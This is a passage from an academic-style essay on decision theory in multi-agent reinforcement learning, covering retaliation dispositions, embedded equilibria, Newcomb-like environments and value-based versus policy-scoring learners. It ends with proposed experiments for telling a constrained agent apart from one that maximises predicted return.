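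The same reasoning applies to training. An outer optimiser can select a retaliator for its high expected return even if not every act of retaliation has the highest return available at the time. A network with fixed weights can't do otherwise, but Parfit's reply to a similar defence applies here too. He says that being unable to overcome a disposition may excuse an act but does not make it rational. Trained retaliators therefore don't refute expected-utility maximisation as a standard for choosing either policies or acts.

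### Several learners at once

The four-step argument began by fixing Ann's learning rule. If both players are learning, neither has a fixed environment in which its policy could be optimal, and their combined learning need not maximise anything that either values.

Suppose Ben cooperates with probability x and Ann with probability y in a single round. Ben's expected payoff is 2y − x and Ann's is 2x − y, so each naive learner lowers its own probability at the same steady rate. Together they climb the function −x − y, which measures how much they defect. That function is neither player's payoff, and the sum of their payoffs, x + y, falls as they learn.

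In matching pennies, the joint process does not maximise any function. Let x and y now be the amounts by which the players' probabilities of heads exceed 1/2. Apart from a constant factor, the payoffs are xy and −xy. With very small steps, x changes at rate y and y at rate −x, so the pair moves in a circle. No function of x and y can increase all the way around the circle, because it must have the same value when the pair returns to its starting point.

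Several learners may at most reach an equilibrium, where none can gain by changing its policy alone. The cooperation between COALA-PG agents is such an equilibrium. Each agent would have earned more if the other had accepted extortion, so their fair terms maximise neither agent's return.

Gauthier's argument has the same problem, because the best disposition depends on the dispositions of others. A person may do well against most people by always fulfilling threats, or by always ignoring them, but Parfit's two islanders die because one has the first disposition and the other has the second. M-FOS and DUOS crashed in Chicken in much the same way.

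### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans, Nasser and their co-authors developed an equilibrium concept for agents that include themselves in their model of the world. Such an *embedded* agent assigns probabilities to possible worlds, each of which includes its own policy, and updates those probabilities as it observes what happens. Its choice can then be evidence of what similar agents will do.

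In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is a best response to its own model, which may treat the other agents' moves as correlated with the agent's own. As in a self-confirming equilibrium, the model needs to be correct only about what actually happens.

The simplest example is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same agent. If each believes that both will make the same move, it expects a payoff of 1 from cooperating and 0 from defecting. Both therefore cooperate, which is consistent with their belief. This follows *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome. *Causal decision theory* considers only what the act causes, so it recommends defecting. Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium, since each copy would gain by defecting if the other's move stayed the same.

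Meulemans and colleagues also show how agents could arrive at this belief. Two identical agents play repeatedly but care only about the current round. Each starts with a probability α that the other is its copy, and otherwise treats it as a random draw from a range of policies. Let mₖ be the probability that a randomly drawn policy defects k times in a row against a defector. After k rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the other agent is a copy has risen to

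α / (α + (1 − α)mₖ).

With the payoffs used here, cooperating is worthwhile once this exceeds 1/2, which happens when α > mₖ/(1 + mₖ). If α is 0.1 and mₖ halves with each round, the agents defect four times and then cooperate for good. If α is too small compared with the initial probability of a permanent defector, they never cooperate.

These agents maximise expected return at the moment they act. They cooperate because they calculate the expectation differently, so cooperation in a single round is not by itself evidence of constraint. It also does not show that an agent reasons about copies. Meulemans and colleagues describe an ordinary agent that cooperates because it falsely believes that its environment copies its moves, and its experience never contradicts this belief.

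Weis and colleagues proved that a fixed point of PPI training is consistent with a subjective embedded equilibrium if each agent's network perfectly predicts the resulting play. The proof fills in each agent's predictions about moves it never makes by assuming that they would bring it the lowest possible reward from then on. With such beliefs, any perfectly predicted pattern of play without randomness meets the equilibrium conditions, including permanent mutual defection and unconditional mutual cooperation. The theorem therefore does little to show whether the agents maximise in a sense that would help to predict their behaviour. In practice, networks usually give every move some probability, so experience can correct many of these false beliefs.

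### When the environment responds to the policy

A copy's move depends on an agent's policy as well as on its acts. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that other drivers' behaviour towards a self-driving car can also depend on both. Once people know that such cars are always careful, they may cut in front of them. If a car instead chose a careful or an aggressive style at random each day, other drivers would not know which to expect, and careful driving might do better.

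Bell and colleagues asked what value-based learners, such as Q-learners, can learn in environments like this. Their main example is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent takes either one closed box or that box together with a second, which certainly contains something. A predictor who knows the agent's policy has filled the closed box only if it expects the agent to leave the second one. If the agent takes one box with probability p, then in Bell and colleagues' version, taking one box earns 10p on average and taking both earns 5 + 10p. Taking both is always worth 5 more. But the policy as a whole earns

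p × 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p,

which is highest when the agent always takes one box.

A learner that keeps trying both acts finds that taking both boxes earns more whatever its current policy is, so it ends up with 5 instead of 10. Bell and colleagues prove more generally that if a value-based learner's estimates become accurate for all acts, and it increasingly chooses the acts with the highest estimates, it can converge only to a *ratifiable* policy. A policy is ratifiable if all its acts are best given that the agent follows that policy. The best policy may not be ratifiable, and in some environments such a learner never converges.

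Ben's retaliation after Ann's mistake is not ratifiable, since forgiving earns more when both play tit-for-tat. If mistakes keep happening, a value-based learner can't settle on retaliating. But the theorem covers only states that the learner visits infinitely often, so it doesn't rule out retaliation if nobody ever defects.

Bell and colleagues leave policy gradients to later work, but the gradient for Newcomb's problem is easy to calculate. If p is the probability of one-boxing, the policy's return is 5 + 5p, which has a derivative of 5. An ordinary policy gradient uses the difference between the expected returns of one-boxing and two-boxing under the current policy, which is 10p − (5 + 10p) = −5. It therefore lowers p, although raising p would increase the return. It leaves out the 10 that comes from the predictor's response to the policy, much as the naive update leaves out the opponent's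 response.

Methods that score whole policies, such as the evolution strategies that trained Shaper, can avoid this error. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners that assigned values directly to policies came to choose the best one. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) treats Bell and colleagues' result as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. Gauthier's disagreement with the self-interest theory therefore matters in practice when choosing an algorithm, because learning the value of each act can remove a disposition that scoring whole policies would keep. The scorer's decision theory can matter too, since Oesterheld (2019) found that when an agent maximises a score from an overseer, the agent's own decision theory determines its behaviour in some situations and the overseer's does in others.

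### Observations that would separate the views

A forced defection can show whether an agent retaliates in states that play rarely reaches, but not why. The agent may be maximising return according to a false model. PPI agents would allow a closer test, because their networks predict the opponent's moves as well as their own. An experimenter could force a defection, use the network to simulate what follows each possible reply, and compare the predicted returns with what the agent does. If the network predicts that retaliating earns more, the agent may just be maximising predicted return, even if the prediction is wrong. If it predicts that forgiving earns more and the agent still retaliates, the retaliation comes from a disposition rather than from maximising predicted return.

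A single choice would not settle this. Weis and colleagues set β, the weight on estimated returns, to 0.01. At that weight, raising an action's estimated return by 10 raises its relative probability by only about 10%, so a PPI agent mostly follows its habits even though it plans again before every move. The experimenter would have to check whether the retaliation persists as these small changes accumulate over further training.

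Another test is to stop the opponent's learning. Suppose Ann becomes a fixed tit-for-tat player who occasionally makes mistakes, and Ben can tell learners from fixed players because he has trained with both. Ben should start to forgive her mistakes if he is solving the larger decision problem, and keep retaliating if he is constrained. Partway through mixed training, Weis and colleagues' agents defected heavily against fixed strategies that did not behave like tit-for-tat, but were starting to cooperate more with other learners. Their cooperation depended on how the opponent responded, which favours the larger-problem account, but the experiments did not test whether agents retaliate when doing so lowers their own reward.

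The last round of a game gives a cleaner test, if the agent can detect that it is the last. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting then gives the highest payoff, so only cooperation would be evidence of constraint. In the ultimatum game over $10, refusing a final offer of $2 would also be evidence, since the responder loses $2 and can't improve any later offer. The test wouldn't work on a network that can't count the rounds, because it might cooperate or refuse without detecting that the game was about to end.

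The agent could also resume training once the reason for its disposition is gone. Hutter's naive learners lost their reciprocity under further training and his LOLA agents kept it, but the LOLA agents' opponents were still learning, so retaliation could still benefit the agents by influencing what their opponents learned. A frozen opponent would remove that benefit, but LOLA might still retaliate because its update assumes that the opponent is about to take another learning step. Setting the assumed step size η to zero would correct this error. If the retaliation then disappeared with more training, it had come from the false assumption and not from a commitment that the agent would keep when free to revise it.
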